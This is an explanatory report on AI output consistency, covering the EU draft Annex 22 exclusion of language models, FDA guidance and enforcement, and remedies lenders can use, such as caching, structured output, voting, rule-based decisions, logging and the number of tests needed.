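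The test set has to be large enough to give adequate statistical confidence, both overall and in each subgroup, such as each type of defect. If a model catches all 299 defective vials in a test, the manufacturer can be 95 percent confident that the model misses no more than about 1 percent of defective vials. Reaching that standard for each of five types of defect would take about 1,500 defective vials.

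Developers must not have used the test data to build the model. The factory has to restrict and log access to that data, and anyone who may have seen it should normally not help train the same model. During testing, the system should record which features led to each decision. For the vial-inspection model, a heat map over the photograph could show that the model was reacting to a reflection instead of a crack.

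The system should also log a confidence score for each result where possible, and the draft suggests marking very uncertain cases "undecided". Once the model is in use, the factory has to keep it under change control, detect unauthorised changes, and monitor its performance and inputs. Input monitoring matters because a change in conditions, such as a failing lamp above the conveyor belt, could make a tested model unreliable even if its weights stay the same.

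### Would a repeatable language model pass?

A manufacturer could download a language model, freeze its weights and run it with the batch-invariant arithmetic that made 1,000 answers about Feynman identical. That system would be static under the draft's definition, and it would meet the wording on determinism because it would return identical outputs for identical inputs.

The draft would exclude large language models by name, with no exception for those that give repeatable outputs. The sentence that names them begins "Following the above", which presents the exclusion as a consequence of the rules on static and deterministic models. A manufacturer could therefore argue that the exclusion should cover only language models that break those rules. An inspector could reply that the plain wording covers every language model, and few manufacturers would risk a product on winning that argument.

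The phrase suggests that the drafters thought variable output was inherent to language models. Thinking Machines Lab published evidence against this view two months after the draft appeared.

A strict reading of the draft could also exclude models it is meant to allow. An image classifier running on a GPU can have the same rounding differences as a language model if the number of images processed together varies. The draft sets no tolerance for these differences and doesn't define "output". If the confidence score counts as output, a change in its sixth decimal place would make the classifier non-deterministic.

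Determinism also does not guarantee that the vial inspector will make the same decision about the same vial every time. Two photographs of a vial differ slightly in light and position, so the model rarely receives identical inputs on the production line. It could reject a cracked vial on one pass and accept it on the next while still meeting the draft's definition. Determinism is more useful after a cracked vial reaches a pharmacy, because an investigator can rerun the stored photograph and reproduce the model's decision.

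Drapeau argues that language models would struggle to meet several other requirements, which gives the exclusion a better justification than variable output alone. One is that test data must be independent of the training data. He says this cannot be proven for a model trained on a vast collection of web text that the user cannot inspect. His claim is too strong, because the draft accepts test data captured after training. A factory could test a downloaded model on confidential records it created after the model's release.

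His point about explanations is stronger. The draft mentions SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a prediction, and LIME, which fits a simpler model around a single prediction. These methods are much harder to apply to a large language model. The model's own explanation can't replace them because it may be inaccurate.

The usefulness of confidence scores depends on the task. A token's probability measures how likely the model is to write it, not whether the resulting statement is true. If the model only has to label an incident high, medium or low risk, a factory could check how often labels with a probability above 95 percent are correct, and use the results to set a threshold. A five-page report contains many separate claims, and no single probability shows which of them are false. A repeatable model that only assigns labels could therefore meet much of the draft,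 but the draft excludes it along with models that write whole reports.

### Variation that factories already control

Medicine makers already validate processes whose results vary. Ulrich Köllisch, a consultant interviewed in Pharmaceutical Online's *Controls For Retrieval-Augmented Generation In GxP*, gives the example of visual inspection, which factories validate with statistical methods. He thinks similar methods could work for probabilistic AI. Drapeau adds the examples of factory workers and of tests that measure a medicine's potency by its effect on living cells. Factories train operators, give them procedures, monitor their work and name who is accountable, without requiring the operators to be deterministic.

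A laboratory can fairly easily keep the variation of a potency test within limits. It measures the same sample repeatedly to learn how much the results vary, sets a limit on that variation, and includes a reference sample of known strength each time it runs the test. It can also average several results. If single measurements are typically off by 10 percent, the average of four is typically off by about 5 percent, provided the errors are independent.

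The comparison works well for a language model that chooses among a few labels, because a tester can count wrong labels as easily as missed cracks, but it works less well for free text. A potency result may be 10 percent too high, but a model that writes a storage instruction could put 25°C where the medicine needs 5°C. An error rate of one in 1,000 documents doesn't limit how much harm such an error can do.

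Drapeau makes the comparison with operators and also gives the main reply to it. In validation, past tests are evidence about future production only if the system stays sufficiently similar. The provider of a hosted model can make changes that the manufacturer cannot see. Operators change too, but a factory can observe and retrain them. Nobody outside the provider can inspect the model's training data either, so the manufacturer knows much less about a hosted model than about a variable laboratory test.

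This reply is convincing for hosted models, but it has little to do with whether outputs repeat:

| System | Same output for the same input? | Can the factory freeze it? | Critical use under the draft? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on the factory's computer | Yes, if the arithmetic is repeatable | Yes | Yes, after testing |
| Language model on the factory's servers, ordinary sampling | No | Yes | No |
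| Language model on the factory's servers, repeatable mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rented language model | Not reliably | No | No |

A manufacturer can freeze a downloaded language model as easily as an image classifier, so hidden changes are no reason to exclude it. With a rented model, the manufacturer would have trouble meeting the draft's other rules even if the inspectors deleted the sentence on determinism. It must review documentation of the model's training and testing, even when a supplier did the work, and evaluate every change to the model.

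### A person checking every output

The draft lets a manufacturer test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision. The manufacturer must then document that person's responsibility, keep records of the reviews, and monitor the person's training and consistency as it would for any manual task. Depending on the risk, someone may have to check every output. This allowance applies only to models that the draft covers, so a manufacturer could not use it to justify using a language model for critical work.

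People who check every output can still miss a serious fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client whose AI tool rated the risk of deviations (departures from approved procedures). The quality team approved each rating, and each looked reasonable. A review of several months' results showed that the tool had rated every deviation at one site medium or low, although some should have been high. The tool had been trained on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging, so words the tool relied on, such as "sterile", were missing.

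A simple count can reveal such a fault. If 15 percent of deviations at comparable sites are high-risk, a site with 40 deviations has about a 0.15 percent chance of having no high-risk ones, so a quality manager who sees that result should investigate.

Better models may make the reviewer's job harder. O'Connell, in *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape*, warns that reviewers may miss rare but critical flaws as systems become more reliable. If one document in 500 contains a serious error and a reviewer reads ten a day, the reviewer will see such an error about once every ten working weeks. Drapeau suggests testing whether reviewers can find specific faults, such as an invented reference or an altered fact, under realistic time pressure. That would provide much better evidence than a training certificate.

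Drapeau would also test the person and the system together, as factories do in a media fill. In that test, operators run a sterile filling line with a nutrient liquid in place of the medicine, so that any microbes that get in will grow. A failure counts against the whole process, whether the equipment or an operator caused it. He wants manufacturers to qualify a particular person to use a particular version of an AI system for a particular task, and to reassess that qualification whenever the person, version or task changes. The idea is sound but labor-intensive. If 20 reviewers each use a system for three tasks, a new version would require 60 reassessments.

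### The inspectors reconsider

The consultation on the draft closed in October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked regulators to allow generative AI in critical applications under a "robust risk-based framework". The regulators took no position at the meeting.

The consultation suggested support for potentially allowing generative AI, according to *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's web page for a later workshop. That support probably reflects manufacturers' views more than patients', because the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* mainly encouraged organisations involved in GMP to respond.

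The drafters were considering whether to judge models by how they affect product quality and patient safety, and how a manufacturer can reduce the risks, rather than by whether they are deterministic or probabilistic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' working group, described this possible change in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*. Under such a rule, a language model that suggests old records for an investigator to read might be acceptable, while one that releases batches on its own probably would not be.

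EMA held a workshop on the question on June 30 and July 1, 2026, with an open session the first day and a closed meeting of the drafters the second. EMA asked experts how far guardrails, meaning controls that check or block a model's output, can prevent or contain errors and invented data, and how they can stay effective when the model changes. It also asked whether some critical decisions should remain off limits regardless of safeguards. *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists only speakers from industry associations for the six topics, so the drafters had good reason to examine their evidence separately.

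If the final text allows models whose outputs vary, it will also need new testing rules. The draft does not require manufacturers to run the same test item more than once, which makes sense only if the result cannot change. A model with variable outputs could pass an item by luck and fail it on a second run.

In February, EMA expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026. By June, it expected publication in early 2027, according to EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026). Drapeau reports that the inspectors planned to give the European Commission a final text in the last quarter of 2026. On November 4, Bhandari wrote that the annex was still a consultation draft, so the exclusion of language models remains a proposal.

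### The American approach

The FDA starts with a model's intended use. Its *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) announced draft guidance on establishing a model's credibility, defined as evidence-based trust in its performance in a particular context of use, meaning its specific role in answering a specific question. The guidance doesn't endorse any type of AI, and it calls for more or less evidence depending on the risk. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) describes a seven-step process.

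Suppose a manufacturer uses a language model to sort complaints about a medicine. If employees read every complaint and the model only sets the order, a changed answer causes a delay. But a changed answer could hide a contaminated batch if nobody reads the complaints labeled harmless. That use would need much stronger evidence, which could include a low disagreement rate along with proof that the labels are correct.

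The American approach is more flexible, but a manufacturer may not know in advance how much evidence will be enough, so the FDA encourages companies to consult it early. The European draft makes clear what is allowed before a manufacturer spends money on a system. The American guidance also differs in scope, covering manufacturing only where a model produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. The FDA lists it as a draft with non-binding recommendations.

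In April 2026, the FDA applied its existing manufacturing rules to AI in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a Michigan company that made homeopathic products, including ones labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Inspectors found insects and filth in the factory, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. The company had also used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production records, which contain the instructions for making each batch. According to Manufacturing Chemist, the letter is believed to be the first FDA enforcement action to name misuse of AI as a manufacturing violation.

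The FDA objected to the company's failure to check whether the documents were accurate and complied with the rules, not to its use of AI. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised person in its quality unit must review and clear any output. The European draft might not allow this work even with that review, because it is hard to argue that the instructions for making a medicine have no direct impact on its quality.

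The letter does not mention variation between answers, and repeatable output would not have solved the company's problem. The company had sold its products without validating the process, and the owner told inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned the requirement. A deterministic agent would have left it out every time. A reviewer who didn't know about the requirement could have approved the documents without noticing the omission.

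## The remedies compared, and how to test for consistency

A firm that cannot freeze its model, or doubts that reviewers will catch every error, has other ways to make its decisions more consistent. It can reuse stored answers, force answers into a fixed format, take a vote over several runs, leave the decision to ordinary rules, or train the model to treat different wordings alike. Each method has limits. For example, a stored answer does not help an applicant who words the same facts differently, and a fixed format does not prevent an approval from turning into a refusal.

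These remedies matter more now that many new models no longer let users set a low temperature. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) repeated coding tasks on Claude Opus models and found that a higher reasoning setting reduced variation between runs. A lender could try this, but it would have to measure the effect on its own files, because a coding score behaves differently from a yes-or-no decision.

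### Reusing stored answers

An output cache sits between a lender's software and the model. It computes a short code from each request and checks whether a past request had the same code. If one did, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model, so a file submitted twice gets the same decision and stated reason with very little extra computation. The code has to cover everything that could properly change the answer, including the instructions, the policy documents and the model version. If it covered only the applicant's file, the cache would keep returning decisions made under last year's lending policy.

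Exact-match caching seldom helps with loans, because two loan files are rarely identical character for character. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested two existing kinds of cache on instructions that never repeated. The exact-match cache never found a stored answer, while the other accepted similar requests and every answer it reused was wrong. A lender can get more exact matches by removing names and reference numbers before the lookup, which would also give two applicants with identical finances the same answer.

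A cache makes the result of the first run permanent. Suppose the model approves a certain file in half of its runs. If the first run produces a refusal, every later request with the same content gets a refusal too. This stops people from reapplying until they are approved, but the refusal was still a matter of chance.

A cache makes mistakes permanent in the same way. *Many Steps into One* (2026) tested a cache on tasks where the live model was right only 8 to 38 percent of the time. Between 62 and 92 percent of the reused answers were wrong, matching the model's own error rate. The cache limits how often a reused answer differs from what the model would have produced, so it does not protect against the model's own errors.

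Caches that accept similar requests add errors. They turn each request into a list of numbers, compare it with the lists for earlier requests, and reuse an answer if the similarity is above a threshold. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026), in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching*, measured the errors on about 210,000 requests. The last column of this table shows the number of wrong answers divided by the number of reused answers.

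| Type of request | Similarity threshold | Requests that got a reused answer | Wrong answers, out of all requests | Wrong answers, out of reused ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 0.80 | 99.7% | 11.4% | 11% |
| Chatbot conversations | 0.99 | 36.1% | 2.7% | 7% |
| Web searches | 0.80 | 85.6% | 34.3% | 40% |
| Web searches | 0.99 | 10.9% | 1.4% | 13% |

People who checked a sample found that the benchmark's labels were unreliable for very similar requests, so the true error rates are lower. But such a cache can still match similar requests that need different answers, such as "How do I pause my subscription" and "How do I cancel my subscription." According to *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap so heavily that no single threshold separates them.

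Xin and Abouelseoud also had a small second model check doubtful matches before the cache used them. This added at most about 19 milliseconds to the average request. An off-the-shelf checker helped a little with conversations but made results worse for searches. After training on examples from the same kind of request, the checker beat a plain threshold in all 18 comparisons.

A few wrong matches may be tolerable when customers ask about opening hours. With loans, a wrong match gives one applicant another person's decision, possibly with that person's details in the stated reasons. A lender should therefore reuse decisions only when the match is exact.

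### Forcing answers into a format

With structured output, the model fills in a form. A lender's form might have a field called "decision" that can contain only "approve" or "decline". At each step the software works out which tokens would keep the form valid, blocks all the others, and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. If p(v) is the original probability of a valid token v, its new probability is

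q(v) = p(v) / Σᵤ p(u)

where the sum runs over the valid tokens. Suppose the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.36, "decline" 0.34, and various other openings, such as "Based on", a total of 0.30. Blocking the other openings raises "approve" to 0.51 and "decline" to 0.49. Every answer now has the right form, and two runs still disagree half the time.

A field's name can influence what the model writes in it. As *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out, the model produces the name before the value, so the name is part of the text it uses to predict the value. Renaming a field from "approve_loan" to "loan_is_safe" might change some decisions, even if the lender's other software treats both names the same way. A lender should test such a change as it would test a new prompt.

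Output in a valid format can also contain wrong facts. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) had 21 models extract facts from documents into a set format. GPT-5.4, which ranked first overall, followed the format 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of its values were correct, and only 46.9 percent of its responses were entirely correct. The scoring was strict, counting "United States" as wrong where the answer key had "American", so the share of harmful errors was probably lower. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), enforcing the format changed accuracy by 0.0 percentage points for Llama and Mistral models that already produced valid requests to other software.

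A fixed format helps with consistency mainly by making disagreement easy to count. A program can compare 10,000 "decision" fields in seconds, whereas a person would have to interpret 10,000 letters. The format can also limit the stated reasons to a list the lender's lawyers have approved.

### Taking a vote

If a model gives the right answer with probability p, independently on each run, then a majority of five runs is right with probability

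p⁵ + 5p⁴(1 − p) + 10p³(1 − p)²

The three terms are the chances of five, four and three right answers. Voting makes a fairly reliable answer much more reliable, and it makes a usually wrong answer worse:

| One run is right | A vote of five is right | Two single runs disagree | Two votes disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 18% | 2% |
| 80% | 94% | 32% | 11% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 43% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
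| 20% | 6% | 32% | 11% |

The second and last rows have the same disagreement rates, so a firm that measured only consistency could not tell whether voting had nearly eliminated its errors or made them almost universal. Voting changes nothing when a model is right exactly half the time, and when the model is right only slightly more often, accuracy rises very slowly as runs are added. A model that is right 55 percent of the time would need a vote of about 270 runs to reach 95 percent.

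Close votes are therefore unstable in practice. *Route-Verify-Vote* (2026) took a vote of 16 runs on each of 1,000 questions. On 201 questions, the leading answer was ahead by six votes or fewer. After 16 more runs, the winner changed on 33 of those 201.

Liu (2026) proves in *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* that two runs per case are often enough to tell a firm whether voting would help, provided the right answers are known. A vote of three is sure to raise average accuracy if pairs with one right answer are more than twice as common as pairs with none. Suppose a lender runs 1,000 test files twice. On 80 files one of the two answers is right, and on 30 both are wrong. Since 80 is more than twice 30, a vote of three should help, allowing for sampling error. The disagreement rate here is 8 percent, and the gain in accuracy cannot exceed half of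 that, or 4 percentage points.

Voting helps only when answers vary between runs. When Liu raised the temperature of a small Llama model from 0.2 to 2, its single answers became less accurate, but the gain from voting over five answers rose from about zero to 2.6 points. *Rating Roulette* (2025) compared voting with switching off sampling in models that grade other models' work. A majority vote of three runs matched human ratings better than a typical single run, while switching off sampling lowered accuracy.

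For agents, requiring unanimity seems more useful than taking a majority vote. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), a majority vote across three runs improved accuracy by only 0 to 2 points. Accepting an answer only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left about four in ten questions unanswered. A lender would need many employees to handle all of those cases.

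A vote across runs cannot remove an influence that affects every run in the same way. A lender might save money by putting ten applications into one prompt, but the model's verdict on each could then depend on the other nine. *Judged in Company* (2026) grouped the same items in two different ways and found that some verdicts flipped between the groupings. Voting over nine different orders within each group left 52 to 60 percent of the flips and cost nine times as much. Sending each application separately avoids the problem.

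A vote on the decision also doesn't settle the reasons for it. If four of five runs refuse the car loan, two might cite the applicant's eight months in the job and two the debt payments. The lender could have each run pick its reasons from a fixed list and count those too, but it would need a rule for ties, and the most common reason might still not be the one that led to the refusal.

### Letting fixed rules decide

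In a split design, the language model only extracts a short list of facts from payslips, bank statements and letters, such as monthly income, monthly debt payments and months in the current job. Ordinary software then applies the lender's policy to those facts. *From Accuracy to Auditability* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of reproducibility in financial AI by Amazon researchers, describes a move towards such designs, in which the model cannot do the calculations or set the final risk score.

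The telephone triage system that applied a guideline step by step worked this way, and it changed its advice in only 3 of 50 cases, compared with 10 for the model alone. Narrow questions also tend to get more consistent answers. *The Stability Trap* (2026) had models repeatedly check whether other models' writing followed instructions. On checks such as whether a text contained an exact phrase, repeated verdicts agreed 100 percent of the time for all 16 combinations of models. However, ordinary software could have done some of those checks, and they are easier than reading a crumpled payslip.

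The weak point of a rule is its cutoff. In the earlier example, the model reported an applicant's monthly income as $4,700 on one run, with a bonus, and as $4,200 on the next. If the applicant's debt payments are $1,750 a month, they take up 37 percent of the first figure and 42 percent of the second, so a rule that refers everyone above 40 percent would refer the applicant only on the second run. The lender can tell the model whether to count bonuses, have it extract the figures three times, and ask an employee to check the payslip whenever the results fall on different sides of the cutoff. This is much easier than judging creditworthiness, because the payslip shows which figure is right.

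The split design also does the most to make stated reasons accurate. The software can record that the applicant failed the 40 percent rule, and that reason is necessarily true if the extracted facts are right. When the lender changes models, it can run old files through the new one and compare the extracted facts field by field, while the rules stay the same.

Writing the rules takes work, and rules handle unexpected circumstances badly. An applicant who missed a payment while in hospital may deserve a different answer from one who forgot, but a rule that counts late payments will treat them alike. The lender can add a field for such explanations and send applications that include one to a person.

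### Training a model to ignore wording

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, tried to reduce inconsistency at its source. They used real questions about jobs and investment, each in a male and a female version, and a small Llama model with 1 billion weights. At each training step the model wrote three answers to each version. Every answer received a reward

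R = αH + βF

where H measures how much information the answer contains, F is higher when the two versions' answers have similar values of H, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. The training then made answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The measure of information was Shannon entropy, which depends only on how often each symbol occurs in a text. Before training, the average entropy for job questions was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women, and afterwards it was 4.56 for both. For investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03. But neither original gap was statistically significant, so the training may have removed a difference that was only noise. Of the 51 individual questions, 3 had a significant gap before training and 2 had one afterwards, and chance alone would produce two or three.

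Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers give the same advice. "Pay off the loan before you invest" and "invest before you pay off the loan" contain the same words, so they have the same entropy and would get the highest score for consistency. A reward that compared the recommendations would test the idea much better.

For now, a lender should regard training for consistency as an experiment. The lender would need access to the model's weights, or a provider willing to do the training, and would have to repeat the training for every new model. Rewriting all applications in one plain style is cheaper, but in Priest's test of consumer complaints, rewriting reduced differences between groups without making individual decisions noticeably more stable.

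### What the log has to hold

Whichever remedy a firm chooses, it needs a record of each decision. To reconstruct one, an auditor needs seven things:

| Item | What to store |
|---|---|
| Input | The applicant's file exactly as the model received it, including spaces and line breaks |
| Retrieved documents | The full text of each passage, in order, because the document store may change later |
| Prompt | All instructions, with the names and permitted values of any fields |
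| Model version | The exact identifier, and the serving software and hardware if the firm runs its own servers |
| Settings | What the firm requested, and what the provider actually applied if it reports this |
| Output | The complete answer, before any other software shortened or corrected it |
| Reviewer | Who checked the answer, what that person saw, and what they changed |

The remedies give a firm more to record. A firm that votes among five answers should save all five, because a record of the winner alone wouldn't show whether the vote was unanimous or three to two. If it reuses an answer, it should log which earlier run produced it. In a split design, it should log the extracted facts and the version of the rules.

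*The Constraint Tax* (2026), an experiment on small models, is a good example of what to log for structured output. For every run, it recorded the prompt, the required format, the software that enforced that format, the raw text, and whether the text passed each check. Firms should also keep failed attempts. If a system retries whenever an answer doesn't fit the required format, an applicant's case may have been run several times, and a log of only the last run would not show that.

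Zhou and colleagues describe logs that make tampering visible. Each record includes a hash of the record before it, so altering an old entry would break the chain from that point on. Some of these systems also save the model's weights and random seeds at the time of each decision. Only a firm with its own copy of the model can do that, and storing so much data could be expensive.

### Four kinds of test

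The simplest consistency test sends the same request more than once. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026), a set of tests for models that grade other models, duplicates each item and compares the scores. Because the items are identical, any difference must come from the system. The tester should start a new conversation each time, spread the runs over busy and quiet hours, and switch off the output cache, which would otherwise repeat a stored answer without running the model and make the system look perfectly consistent.

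Rewording an application shows whether the decision depends on how the applicant writes. Someone has to check that every version states the same facts, and the tester has to separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation. If identical files disagree in 3 percent of pairs and reworded files in 9 percent, wording accounts for the additional 6 percentage points. Some measures combine the two effects. For example, *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a consistency rate that measures agreement across evaluation settings such as ten prompts or five seeds. A lender should report the results for prompts and seeds separately to know what to fix.

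Irrelevant changes include a different name, a different order for the attached documents, or a new field name in the form. The tester should also try changes that ought to matter. If doubling an applicant's debts never alters the decision, the model is probably not using them.

To check whether an update changed a model's decisions, a lender can rerun a fixed set of files. Suppose it approved 60 percent of applicants in autumn and 55 percent in spring. Either the applicants or the model could have changed, and rerunning the autumn files on the updated model helps distinguish the two explanations. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends the same check for models that mark exams, and notes that examiners already do it with human markers. The lender should compare how often the old and new versions disagree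 with how often two runs of the old version disagree. If both rates are 3 percent, there is no sign that the update mattered.

All four tests should compare decisions first, then reasons, and wording last if at all. For agents, the steps they take matter too. *Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) provides statistical methods for testing both final outputs and steps when a request is changed without altering its meaning. For final outputs, it uses a family of averages over groups of runs; the disagreement rate is a simple example. For steps, it uses functions that score how similar two sequences of actions are.

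### How many tests are enough

A test that finds no disagreement does not prove that there is none. If the true disagreement rate is d, then n independent tests all agree with probability (1 − d)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 0.05 and solving for d gives the highest rate that is still plausible at the 95 percent level:

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent tests without a disagreement | Disagreement rate could still be as high as |
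|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

This is why 16 clean results in the IBM study of banking tasks were weak evidence. Even after 300 clean results, a lender that handles 50,000 applications a year might have 500 whose outcome would change on a second run.

The formula requires independent tests, which here means one fresh pair of runs on each randomly chosen file. Running one easy file 300 times would show only that this file is stable. Five runs of one file make ten pairs, but these do not count as ten independent tests because the pairs share runs. A lender with a budget of 600 runs will usually learn most about its whole portfolio by running 300 files twice each. It can then run the borderline files many more times to estimate the odds for each applicant.

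### The metrics proposed for financial AI

Zhou and colleagues propose a set of measures for different kinds of financial AI. Their survey is partly out of date because it relies on SR 11-7, which the American agencies had replaced a month earlier, and repeats the claim about test sizes that Khatchadourian later withdrew. The measures do not depend on SR 11-7 or on that claim.

| Metric | What it measures | Main weakness |
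|---|---|---|
| J@k | Overlap between the top k reasons from two runs | Ignores their order |
| Rank-biased overlap (RBO) | Similarity of two ranked lists, with more weight on the top | The result depends on the chosen weight |
| Cosine variance | How much a fraud-detection network's internal description of an account or transaction changes between runs | Can change without affecting the decision |
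| Pairwise semantic determinism (PSD) | Average similarity in meaning between outputs | Common words can mask a changed name or amount |
| Token determinism index (TDI) | Share of tokens that the model chose with strong evidence | Needs the model's internal scores |
| Deterministic-non-deterministic ratio (DDR) | Variation due to real differences, divided by variation due to noise | Hard to separate the two |

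J@k is the most useful of these for a lender. It divides the number of reasons that two lists share by the number of distinct reasons across the two lists. If one run gives employment, debts and late payments, and another gives employment, debts and recent inquiries, they share two of four distinct reasons, so J@3 is 0.5.

RBO also takes order into account. If A(d) is the share of reasons that the top d places of both lists have in common, then

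RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A(d)

where the sum runs over all depths d, and p is a number below 1 that sets how quickly the weight falls. With p = 0.9, swapping the first two reasons lowers a perfect score of 1 to 0.90, while swapping the ninth and tenth lowers it only to 0.995.

Zhou and colleagues used both measures to show that the reasons generated for a conventional credit model's decisions can also be unstable. They kept each model fixed and repeatedly computed explanations with KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that tests a random sample of feature combinations. On a German credit dataset, J@3 averaged 0.76 with 100 samples and 0.97 with 5,000. TreeSHAP, which calculates exact values for models built from decision trees, scored 1.00 every time.

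They interpret 0.76 as a different set of reasons in roughly one run out of four, which probably understates the problem. That interpretation is correct only if the differing lists have no reason in common. If those lists usually differ in one reason out of three, which seems more likely, nearly half of the pairs differ. An applicant could receive different reasons for the same refusal from the same model, so a lender should use the exact method where it can.

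The evidence for the other measures is thinner. Zhou and colleagues had three small language models extract information from 100 invented suspicious activity reports, changing only the number of GPUs. The one-GPU and four-GPU outputs matched exactly in 82 to 85 percent of cases. PSD ranged from 0.88 to 0.99, which suggests that one model mostly changed its phrasing and the other two sometimes changed more. A lender should not rely on a score like this for decisions, because software that compares whole sentences can rate "approve" and "do not approve" as similar.

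Cosine variance did not track changed decisions in their fraud-detection test. Two types of network scored almost the same, 0.680 and 0.681, but changing the random seed changed the labels of 30 percent of Bitcoin transactions in one and 23 percent in the other. TDI also has a mathematical problem, because adding the same amount to all of a model's scores would raise the index without changing any probability. Zhou and colleagues tested TDI only with a simplified substitute and did not test DDR.

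Other scores can mislead in similar ways. *STED and Consistency Scoring* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) sensibly ignores the order of fields when comparing structured outputs. But its final score depends on how much the similarities between runs vary, not on how high they are, so the formula, taken literally, gives a perfect score to a model whose answers all differ from one another by the same amount. The plain disagreement rate is easier to check and to explain to a regulator.

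### Which remedy meets which need

| Remedy | Identical repeats | Reworded inputs | Version changes | Stable reasons | Audit record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature control | Partly: removes random draws only | No | No | Partly | No |
| Repeatable serving | Yes, on the same hardware and software | No | Shows exactly what an update changed | Yes, for identical inputs | Allows replay, but needs a log |
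| Output cache | Yes, after the first request | No | Keeps old answers until someone clears them | Yes, for stored answers | Holds past outputs only |
| Structured output | Fixes the form, not the decision | No | Keeps the form the same | Limits the choice of reasons | Makes records easier to compare |
| Majority voting | Mostly, except near even odds | Only if the runs use different wordings | No | Only with a separate vote on reasons | Only if the firm saves every vote |
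| Model extracts, rules decide | Mostly, if extraction is stable | Mostly, if extraction is stable | Rules stay fixed; extraction needs retesting | Yes, for the same facts | Good, if the log includes facts and rules |
| Consistency training | Untested | Weak evidence so far | Needs repeating for each model | Untested | No |
| Complete log | No | No | Shows which version the firm used | Preserves the reason given | Yes |

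A lender that rents its model could combine several of these remedies. It could use the model only to extract facts into a fixed form, then apply written rules to those facts. It could also repeat the extraction when a figure is close to a cutoff, and log every step. The lender would still have to test the extraction, but it would no longer depend on the model to weigh the same facts consistently.

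The five needs in the table do not include accuracy. A program that refuses everyone would score perfectly on identical repeats, rewordings, irrelevant changes and reruns. Better models can have a milder form of this problem. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models to produce output with a certain property and then judge whether it had that property. The models that agreed with themselves most often also tended to reproduce more physician-confirmed medical mistakes. This is a correlation among ten models, and agreeing with one's own output is different from repeating an answer, but it is a good reason not to choose a model for its consistency alone.

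A tester can guard against this by sorting files with known correct decisions into the groups from the telephone triage test: always right, always wrong in the same way, and changing between runs. More runs or a vote may help with the last group. When the decision is wrong every time, the lender has to correct the instructions, the rules or the model.
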